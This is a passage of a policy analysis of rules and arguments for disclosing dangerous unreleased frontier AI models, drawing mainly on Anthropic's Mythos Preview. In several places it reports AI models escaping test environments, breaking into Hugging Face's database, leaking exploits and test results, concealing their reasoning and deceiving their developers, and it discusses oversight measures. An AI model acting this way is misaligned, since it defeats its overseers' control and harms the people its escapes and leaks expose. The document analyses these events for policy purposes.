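The auditor must be financially independent of the developer and can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. It checks whether the developer has followed the rules, including those on internal use. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state may receive only the redacted version. An audit could reveal that a company had failed to assess a withheld model properly. But audits happen once a year and test compliance, so a company that handled a dangerous finding correctly could pass without the public learning of it.

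### Reports to regulators in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers to make disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California requires publication, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the act's threshold for "systemic risk". The threshold is normally 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The notice concerns the scale of training and can fall due before anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

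Developers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign it agree to send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model, normally before placing it on the market, and to file initial incident reports within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The full reports are confidential, and the public receives summaries at most.

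These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine breaches in August 2026. They target models that a company places on the European market. A model that an American developer keeps entirely for its own research may fall outside them, however dangerous it is.

### What the 30 days in the executive order precede

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he had abandoned an earlier version because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation. The order instructed officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models.

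The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for government access to a model up to 30 days before its developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* gives the same timing, but other accounts differ. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes access up to 30 days before a broader release, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes access 30 days before deployment.

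The difference affects how early the government learns of a danger. Under an arrangement like Glasswing, the developer would show the model to officials first, then to selected companies, and perhaps months later to the public. The order also invites developers to choose those companies together with the government. But if a developer plans to release a model to nobody, the 30-day period before release does not apply. The developer may still ask the government whether a model under development is powerful enough to be covered, but it is not required to.

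The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability and after consulting other officials. Those officials may share the assessments with developers as appropriate. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under these tests. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply when the government receives a model. This part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

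### The framework that the government did not publish

The White House had finished the framework by 3 August, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials presented it to leading developers on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the government had no plans to make it public.

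People who had attended or heard about the meetings revealed some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. One person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

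Nolan also reported that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials would hold the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and the developer's own employees would have limited access during the review. Limiting employees' access is unusual, because the state laws require reports on internal use but do not restrict it. But the limit would apply only to developers that volunteered, and only once a model was nearly finished, whereas Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared during internal use of early versions. Outsiders cannot check whether the final framework counts the 30 days from release to partners, as the order does, or from release to the public.

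Smaller developers had two main objections. First, they had not seen the rules, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* anticipated that this would make it hard for them to decide whether to take part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers in particular had largely missed the preview. Second, smaller developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Others whom Nolan cites saw an advantage in being excluded, because companies outside the framework face fewer hurdles as they try to catch up. Leaving out open models also excludes those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most.

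On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the White House's AI framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could let those companies shape regulation in their own favour, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

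The government could meet this request more easily than a demand for the results of the reviews, because it could explain who examines a model and what happens afterwards without revealing the classified tests or what a particular model can do. It had still not published the framework by 10 September. CBS News reported that day that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model, but if another developer submitted a model and then withheld it, the public might never know.

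### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, nearly four months after the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later accounts call SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to adopt. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

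The Accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. It doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

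*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed in early December that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

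When a company withholds a model, the Accord would mainly increase the number of people who might learn of a danger. An auditor and a few independent directors could discover that the company had found something alarming and handled it badly. But they report within the company, and none of the four layers requires anyone to inform the government or the public.

### Voluntary testing, shared warnings and Anthropic's Risk Reports

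Developers also give government testers access under separate agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's CAISI examine models before their public release. CAISI would look at cybersecurity, misuse and wider risks to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes the companies as sharing early versions, which could let testers find a danger before a developer settles its plans. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with CAISI and UK AISI.

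Tests done by agreement with a developer are private by default, but the results can be published. UK AISI, for example, published its results on GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. Testers have less reason to warn the public about a model that nobody outside the company can use, and more reason to keep the developer's information confidential.

Warnings under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement stay among its six members. A rival could receive a warning months before any state office receives a quarterly summary, but the warning does not replace that summary.

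In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has set itself rules for when its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, must cover models that only its staff use. These rules could make information about an unreleased model public. Commentators have disputed whether the February 2026 report should have mentioned Mythos Preview.

The dates help explain the disagreement. Staff began using the model on 24 February, so a report completed before then could not have described a model in general internal use, even though the company already had reason to expect a powerful one. A clause that applies only after internal deployment can therefore miss the weeks when a developer first suspects a danger. Outsiders also struggle to enforce a clause that lets the company judge which models matter. California's SB 53 could partly change this, because a company can be fined for breaking such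 a promise if it is part of the framework it publishes under the law.

### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
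| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | No, apart from combined anonymous data |
| California SB 53, in force | Deployment to a third party | Everyone | Before or at deployment | Yes, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Internal-use assessment; incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or an agreed schedule; 72 hours | No, apart from combined anonymous data |
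| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Internal-use assessment; incident | Emergency management agency; for incidents, also the Attorney General | Every three months, or an agreed schedule; 72 hours | No, apart from combined anonymous data |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Being a large developer | Auditor, then the state and the public | Yearly; publication within 30 days of the report | Summary and redacted report |
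| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Reaching the training threshold; placing on the market; serious incident | European Commission and its AI Office | Two weeks; normally before marketing; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Summaries at most |
| US executive order of June 2026, voluntary | Planned release of a covered model to trusted partners | Federal government | Access for up to 30 days beforehand | No |
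| White House Accord, voluntary | Signing the Accord | Internal team, auditor and board committee | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No duty to publish findings |
| CAISI and UK AISI testing, voluntary | Agreement with the developer | Government testers | Usually before public release | Sometimes |
| Frontier Model Forum, voluntary | A member's decision to share | Other members | None known | No |
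| Anthropic's Risk Reports, self-imposed | Conditions in the company's policy | Readers of the report | Set by the policy | Yes, in published reports |

### Dangers that the rules miss

The American state laws are triggered mainly by harm, but a dangerous capability can exist for months before it harms anyone. If a spy copied the weights of a withheld model, the theft would be a critical safety incident under all three laws only if it resulted in death or injury. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have to report that its two escaped models broke into Hugging Face's database. Nobody was hurt, so the duty would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI itself would judge first.

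The state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that escape their developer's or user's control, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It seems to exclude an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in large part because people might use it for attacks. A developer could therefore judge that its most worrying finding did not belong in the confidential summary.

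A threshold based on computing power creates another gap. A company that produced an equally capable hacking model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations to these states for that model. To address this, California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

None of these rules requires a developer to warn the people who could repair the damage. A company can send every summary on time without warning the makers of a vulnerable browser or a hospital that depends on it. The June order comes closest to addressing this. It created a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily work with the government to find flaws and distribute repairs. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools,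 including covered models where appropriate.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would close part of the gap on incidents by requiring developers to report them to the federal government within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, finds that three of its four reporting triggers do not require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report its escaped models within three days. A developer would still have no incident to report if an ordinary test showed that its model could escape but the model had not done so.

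## The case for private handling

A developer that has met its legal duties is mostly free to say nothing in public about a dangerous capability. Supporters of private handling think it should usually stay silent in public. They argue that a public statement helps attackers, pushes rivals to move faster, and makes later warnings harder to believe, and that people have reason to distrust the company making it. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. Much of the material for them comes from critics of how Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview, who did not necessarily want the model kept secret.

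### What attackers learn from an announcement

The argument about attention has three premises. Attackers do not yet know what the new model can do, they would change their plans if they knew, and the developer can privately reach the people who must act. If all three hold, an announcement helps attackers and gives defenders little that a private warning would not.

Attackers can learn from the choice of subject alone, even when the technical details are left out. Bostrom gives the example of a country that concentrates its public discussion on defence against viruses. An enemy may conclude that viral weapons are more promising to research than explosives or chemicals. Defenders' conclusions become more useful to an enemy as defenders get better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

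An announcement also draws attention to the model. A spy who already has a way into the company learns from the announcement which model is worth stealing. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told Security Magazine that Anthropic's marketing message for Mythos was "effectively a challenge", like a hacking contest in which one way to win is to claim unauthorised access to the model. He doubted that people outside the programme would be content to wait for its final report.

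Critics reply that a developer cannot warn thousands of people in secret. After the Mythos announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of Wall Street firms to an emergency meeting on the risks, according to Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat*. Officials could have held such a meeting without any announcement, because the banks are few and easy to find. Nobody can meet privately with everyone who maintains widely used software, and a warning sent to all of them would effectively be public.

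Supporters can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a maintainer needs to know about the flaw in their program but not what found it. An AI developer could report thousands of flaws without mentioning a new model. But it could not privately give the general advice that Carlini and colleagues published in April, because that advice was meant for everyone.

Repairs can also expose a private effort, because anyone can read a fix to an open-source program and work out what was wrong. A sudden run of fixes to decades-old flaws in many unrelated programs would suggest to a careful observer that somebody had a powerful new tool, and the effort would become harder to hide as it fixed more flaws.

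### What rivals learn from an announcement

Rival developers often do not know whether an ability is within reach or how much it would cost to build. If a company publicly claims to have it, rivals may put more money and staff into catching up and test less carefully to save time. On this view, a developer that wants more time for safety work should conceal how far ahead it is.

Anthropic once reasoned in much this way. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it explained that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It was also careful about demonstrating advanced abilities, even without publishing anything. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to offer Claude to customers only when the gap between Claude and the best public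 models had narrowed.

The 2022 decision is the closest thing to a precedent for silence about a lead. Anthropic was worried then about encouraging a race, and no outside group had repairs to make. In the Mythos case in 2026, software makers did have repairs to make, so silence would have had a drawback that it did not have in 2022. Anthropic also did not treat silence as a general principle. It wrote in the same document that if AI safety proved close to unsolvable, its job would be to sound the alarm.

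Secrecy may also protect a large lead less well than a small one. Bostrom considers a country far ahead in military technology and supposes that secrets leak faster as the gap grows, so that it can hide no more than about one generation of weapons. If it invents new generations more quickly, its lead stays the same and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom suggests that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. This implies that keeping quiet is not enough for an AI developer, because a company that conceals its best model and uses it to build a better one has more to hide.

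The argument about rivals also conflicts with some kinds of private handling, because a rival told in confidence can hurry just as much as one that reads it in the news. Google and Microsoft, which both build AI models, were among the first companies to receive Mythos Preview. A developer that accepted the argument would have to avoid telling rivals, and so would lose the chance to warn one that was about to release the same capability without noticing it. Silence also gains only the time until rivals would have found out anyway. For Mythos Preview, that could have been as little as the nine weeks before Anthropic put a successor on general sale.

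### Why people distrust a developer's own warning

An AI company benefits when people think its models are powerful, so a warning that its new model is dangerously capable is also an advertisement. The public cannot check the claim by running the model, because it is withheld. Companies rarely turn down revenue, so a reader who knows nothing else about the developer will reasonably think a commercial motive more likely than unusual scruples. Some readers will then doubt the danger itself because of who announced it.

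Mythos Preview met this reaction immediately. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and judged that it had worked, since many reporters were repeating the company's talking points. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell its potential victims a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs a competitor, and he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. His comparison also misrepresents the money, because Anthropic promised to give its partners $100 million in usage credits, though it planned to charge them once the credits ran out.

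Private handling avoids much of this distrust because the people who receive a private warning can usually test it. A browser maker that receives a working exploit can run it and see whether the browser fails, without having to judge Anthropic's motives. Some critics of the launch therefore suggested that Anthropic could have arranged its tests and partnerships discreetly and left UK AISI to publish an evaluation of the model, as the institute does for other models. They saw no need for a polished Glasswing web page that resembled a product launch.

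That proposal would have removed some grounds for suspicion, but it isn't private handling, because attackers and rivals would have known about the model once UK AISI published its evaluation. Distrust of the developer is a reason to let someone else make the announcement, and a reason for silence only if no trusted body is available to do so.

A warning can be self-interested and still be true. Mint argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably believed the warning, that the threat was probably real and that the company still gained from the publicity. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. As signs of sincerity, Mint cited the revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting the model and its disclosure that the model had escaped from a test environment, which Mint argued a company interested only in sales would have concealed. The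 revenue point is weaker, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity and might have struggled to serve many more customers.

A developer may also have a commercial reason to keep a dangerous finding quiet, such as fear of new regulation, a lawsuit or a fall in its share price. If outsiders should distrust a company that publicises the dangers of its models, they have similar grounds to distrust one that decides for itself that nobody else needs to know.

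### How a doubtful warning weakens the next one

All developers depend on the public's willingness to believe warnings about AI. Some people who take the dangers seriously think this willingness grows when AI visibly causes harm and shrinks when a company makes a claim that sounds self-serving or lacks good evidence. They argue that a company that publicises a moderate danger makes the public less likely to believe a later warning about a severe one, an effect known as warning fatigue. This argument assumes that worse dangers are still to come, that people remember earlier alarms, and that they do not distinguish much between developers.

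In 2019 Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2, according to Mint. OpenAI released the model later that year, and much more powerful ones followed without catastrophe. When Amodei gave a similar warning in 2026, sceptics could easily compare it to the one about GPT-2.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Newport noted that Anthropic had made almost the same claim for its previous model, Opus 4.6, which it said had found more than 500 exploitable zero-days, some of them decades old. The claim for Mythos Preview differed mainly in the number, which was now in the thousands. Newport did not regard a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on one well-known cybersecurity benchmark as evidence of a new kind of ability. The comparison is fair for finding flaws, but the Firefox tests showed a larger change in exploiting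 them.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it blocked most hacking requests in the public version and continued to restrict the version without those blocks. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Marcus dismissed the safeguards as guardrails "tacked" on, and mocked the company for deciding within two months that Mythos was "no longer too dangerous to release". A supporter of private handling can accept that both critics left something out. If many readers shared the critics' impression, the next warning will meet more doubt, whether or not that impression was fair.

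Better evidence might have limited the damage. The system card for Mythos Preview devoted about six of its more than 200 pages to cybersecurity, and there it compared the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones. A sceptic could not tell from those pages whether a competitor's model would have done as well. Even with good evidence, people may conclude that the danger was never real if defenders heed the warning and repair the flaws in time. Many drew that conclusion about the year-2000 computer bug after programmers had spent years fixing it.

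Taken strictly, this argument supports making public announcements rarer and better documented, not ending them. A developer that has never issued a public warning has no record of accurate warnings when it finally needs to issue one, and it will lose more trust if a journalist reveals what it withheld. It also cannot wait for overwhelming evidence, because people may be harmed in the meantime. Private handling can reduce this difficulty by letting a developer report a suspected danger early, on incomplete evidence, to experts who can judge it, and make a public statement only when it has more evidence.

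### What private handling requires in practice

A developer that took these arguments seriously would start with a need-to-know list, which records everyone who has learned of the finding and what each has been told. Someone has to approve each addition, because the risk of a leak grows quickly as the list gets longer. If each organisation on the list has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, independently of the others, the chance that none leaks is about 60% with ten organisations and 8% with fifty, roughly the number that first received Mythos Preview. The developer can limit the harm from a leak by telling each organisation only the part of the finding that concerns it.

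The developer also has to secure the model's weights, since anyone who steals them gets both the capability and the secret. It has to contain the model too, because it cannot promise secrecy if the model might disclose information itself. An early version of Mythos posted its own exploit on public websites, and one of OpenAI's unreleased models put confidential test results on GitHub. Such incidents may become harder to prevent. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relays accounts from inside the two companies of models that concealed their reasoning, and of tests in which staff found it difficult or at times impossible to keep a system under control.

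Next, the developer should choose a named contact in government before it needs one. The contact must be able to receive sensitive material securely and have the authority to act on it, for example by asking for tests of other companies' models. Developers may hesitate to report a risk if doing so could expose them to legal action. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported, participants suggested safe-harbour rules, which protect those who report a risk from some of the legal consequences. They thought that without such protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

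An outside team can review the finding without making it public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes arrangements in which evaluators give the developer their full findings and the public learns nothing, not even that a review took place. This minimises the risk of exposing flaws or trade secrets. The paper also describes a less secretive arrangement, in which the developer may block publication of the findings but must disclose the purpose and dates of the review.

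Finally, the secrecy needs a date for review and a condition that ends it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for researchers who want to withhold hazardous results, and much of it would suit a developer. A committee that includes an independent reviewer completes and signs a form, which must state:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
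- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it
- how much the researchers will disclose, and to whom
- the date or condition for considering wider release

If any of the five is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Anyone who later thinks the restriction is too broad, or finds it still in force after its review date, can demand a second review by a committee with at least half new members.

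For a hacking capability, the condition for ending secrecy might be that software makers have fixed the most serious flaws, that another developer has reached the same level, or that attackers have begun to use the method. Once attackers are using it, secrecy would protect only the developer. If the condition has no deadline, secrecy could continue indefinitely, because repairs can take far longer than expected.

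Navaie also wants a public log that names the signatories and records that a restriction exists, what kinds of material it covers and when the committee will reconsider it. Otherwise, Navaie warns, the exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". Strict private handling cannot include such a log, because attackers and rivals would learn from an entry about a withheld model that there was something to look for. The developer could give the same record to its government contact, but the public would then have to trust that contact to enforce the review date.

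## The case for public announcement

Supporters of public announcement think that people exposed to a danger should not have to depend on the discretion of the company that created it. They give four reasons: defenders unknown to the developer need time to prepare, outsiders should be able to question decisions that affect them, researchers can correct a claim about risk only if they hear it, and legislators can act only on dangers they know about. The argument about preparation is strongest when rivals are close behind the developer, and the one about outside scrutiny is strongest when the developer is far ahead.

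### Time to prepare

The case for warning defenders assumes that others will soon have the same capability, since defenders would have much less to prepare for if the developer could keep it from everyone else for good. The evidence for this was good in the case of Mythos Preview. On the day Anthropic announced the model, OpenAI was finalising a similar one for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Schneier added that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. He thought defenders had an advantage for the moment because finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack, but he expected that advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public. Defenders who hear of the danger early have more time to use it.

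The argument also assumes that the developer cannot warn all the right people in private. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, explain why it will miss some of them. They expect a model like Mythos to do best on software resembling its training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, whose makers were among the first to get access. On its own, the model is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical device software and regional banks' systems, but an attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the expertise it lacks. Anthropic's engineers also lack that expertise, so they may not know whom to warn.

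Some dangers have no obvious person to warn. In February 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for calling its handling of GPT-2 "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. EFF pointed out that this practice ends with publication, but OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. There was also no software maker to notify, so society as a whole had to learn about the problem and find ways to detect or manage it. EFF argued that delay without public understanding would only raise the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model in the meantime.

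EFF was criticising a company that had announced its model but explained little, so its reasoning applies even more strongly to complete silence. But the argument is too strong for a hacking model, because a browser maker given a few weeks' private notice can fix a flaw, and delaying the announcement then reduces the danger. For such flaws, the need for preparation supports a short private period followed by an announcement, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

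A public announcement does not guarantee that people will prepare. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that, five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks was running out.

### Outside scrutiny of the people who decide

A company with sole control of a powerful model makes choices for people who have no say in them. Schneier and Lie say Anthropic behaved responsibly and see its restriction of Mythos Preview as evidence of seriousness, but they object that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked a hospital's software, patients would suffer. Outsiders could at least complain about Anthropic's choice of partners, because they knew it had chosen some.

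*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) makes the fullest case against hiding a model. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He predicts that a company's leaders would keep such a system secret for months while using it to build better ones, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. A few dozen people would judge whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of the first group's concerns to take seriously.

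Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with a system that did not share their aims, and would fail to notice. If the system did work as intended, the same few people would hold unprecedented power, and even well-meaning ones would be tempted to abuse it. Informing the White House would not solve the problem, because a president who was in on the secret would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor. The essay cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. The secrecy was more effective at keeping the project from Congress than from the Soviet Union, whose spies found out anyway.

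This argument is weaker when a model's danger lies in one skill, since a good hacking tool does not by itself let its owner take over a government. The argument has become more relevant as the gap between internal and public models has grown. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their strongest models could ever be released safely. If the companies had announced this themselves, outsiders could have questioned them without waiting for a leak. But an announcement would not have transferred any power, and Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still decide under a policy of openness.

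### Correcting mistaken claims about risk

A developer can overestimate or underestimate how dangerous its model is. Aisle could test Anthropic's alarming claims because Anthropic had published descriptions of some of the flaws. Schneier and Lie then pointed out that Anthropic had not reported how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. The expert check of the model's severity ratings does not provide that figure. Independent researchers had found that similar models that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent ones in repaired code.

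The missing number, how many false flaws the model reports, affects how dangerous it is. Suppose the model finds 100 real flaws. If it also reports 20 false ones, an unskilled attacker can try them all. If it reports 10,000 false ones, somebody has to sort through them, which makes the model much less useful to a person who has neither the training nor a second tool to do so.

Outsiders may be even more useful when a developer's own assessment is reassuring. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Outside researchers can suggest better tests only if they know the model exists.

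Cotra (2026), who investigates AI developers at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish far too little for this kind of correction. The paper is about the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing the evidence lets competitors copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. It also lets outside scientists examine the evidence, and they would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from going faster. Readers can also judge whether an evaluator was thorough or too friendly to the company that gave it access.

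An announcement without evidence provides few of these benefits and can leave the public worse informed. OpenAI gave a few journalists access to the full GPT-2 model before publishing its post about it. EFF complained that this led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while independent researchers received a list of general risks and no rigorous assessment they could examine.

### What legislators hear about

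Most reports that developers must now file are confidential, and legislators often learn of a danger when the public does. Four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, its policy director, Jack Clark, testified to Congress about the model and described staged release as a prototype for responsible norms, The Decoder recounts. In August 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed misconduct by its models, House Democrats sent the company 23 questions with a two-week deadline. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. The following month, senators of both parties demanded information about the break-in at Hugging Face, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

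The response to the November leak was even faster. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that four senators called for action within about a day. Among them, Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, Bernie Sanders wanted a halt to advanced development, and Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the next year.

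These cases show that publicity gets legislators' attention, but not that it leads to laws. House Democrats were in the minority in August and could not compel anyone to testify. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicted that they would struggle to pass laws even after they take control of Congress, because legislation moves slowly and President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

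A developer could instead brief a legislative committee in confidence, but its members would struggle to win votes for a bill whose purpose they could not explain to colleagues or constituents. The public also has a stake in the law, and people cannot lobby for or against a rule when they don't know what prompted it.

### How much to make public

Supporters of announcement disagree about how far it should go. At a minimum, a developer can say that it has a dangerous model, that it is withholding it and why, but a statement with so little detail gives researchers almost nothing to test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported, for example, that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework.

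Others want developers to publish their evidence. Schneier and Lie ask for independent audits, compulsory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but they do not ask Anthropic to make Mythos widely available. Cotra accepts that companies will have to redact some trade secrets, and notes that METR itself published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face incident but not its prompts or code. Evidence about whether a model obeys its developer is easier to publish safely than evidence about its hacking ability, because the most convincing proof of that ability is often a working attack.

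Kokotajlo proposes something between publishing evidence and releasing the model. Once a company's systems reached certain benchmark scores, it would post the scores of its best internal models. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally, publish its argument that it was not endangering the public, and let employees criticise that argument without approval. The company would keep the weights secret. Kokotajlo admits that malicious people would learn some things sooner, but expects ten to a thousand times more brainpower to go into examining the safety argument and the models. Kokotajlo expresses little confidence in the details.

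The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes furthest, proposing in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no company should be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies would add safeguards against misuse before release, and could make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research. Patel reasons that if a company cannot trust its safeguards with ordinary users, it should not trust the same model to design the next one. Brinton similarly proposes, in *If it's not safe for the public*, that developers be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research.

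That reasoning works for a model that might escape its developer's control, but it is less convincing when the danger comes from the user. A model that would help a terrorist make a pathogen may be safe enough for vetted staff to use, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion customers. Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a customer making a weapon would also miss misbehaving AI agents inside the company. But the two tasks differ, because a customer can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. Releasing a safeguarded version would also leave part of the withheld model untested. In Patel's own example, Anthropic could use Mythos internally once Fable was on sale, but Fable's safeguards block the hacking abilities that most worried Anthropic.

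### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Altman and others have complained that announcing a danger also advertises a product. Supporters of announcement cannot deny this, but they can ask developers to give readers reason to believe the warnings.

The most useful support for a public warning is evidence that other people can check. It should include failures as well as successes, compare the model with competitors' models, and describe the tests well enough for someone else to repeat them. An advertiser has reason to leave out whatever weakens the story, so OpenAI's hand-picked samples of GPT-2's writing did little to distinguish a warning from publicity, although OpenAI did say how often the model failed. Anthropic did better with its Firefox experiment, because it reported that nearly all of the successful exploits relied on two flaws. Its reporting on false alarms was worse, and Schneier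 and Lie called what the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes".

Readers can also look at what the company loses by issuing the warning. Political scientists call a statement a costly signal when the speaker loses something by making it or by going back on it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* explains that the loss can be political, reputational or monetary. Anthropic's usage credits for its Glasswing partners were only partly costly in this sense, because free use also attracts customers. Its cash gifts for open-source security were much smaller but harder to recover.

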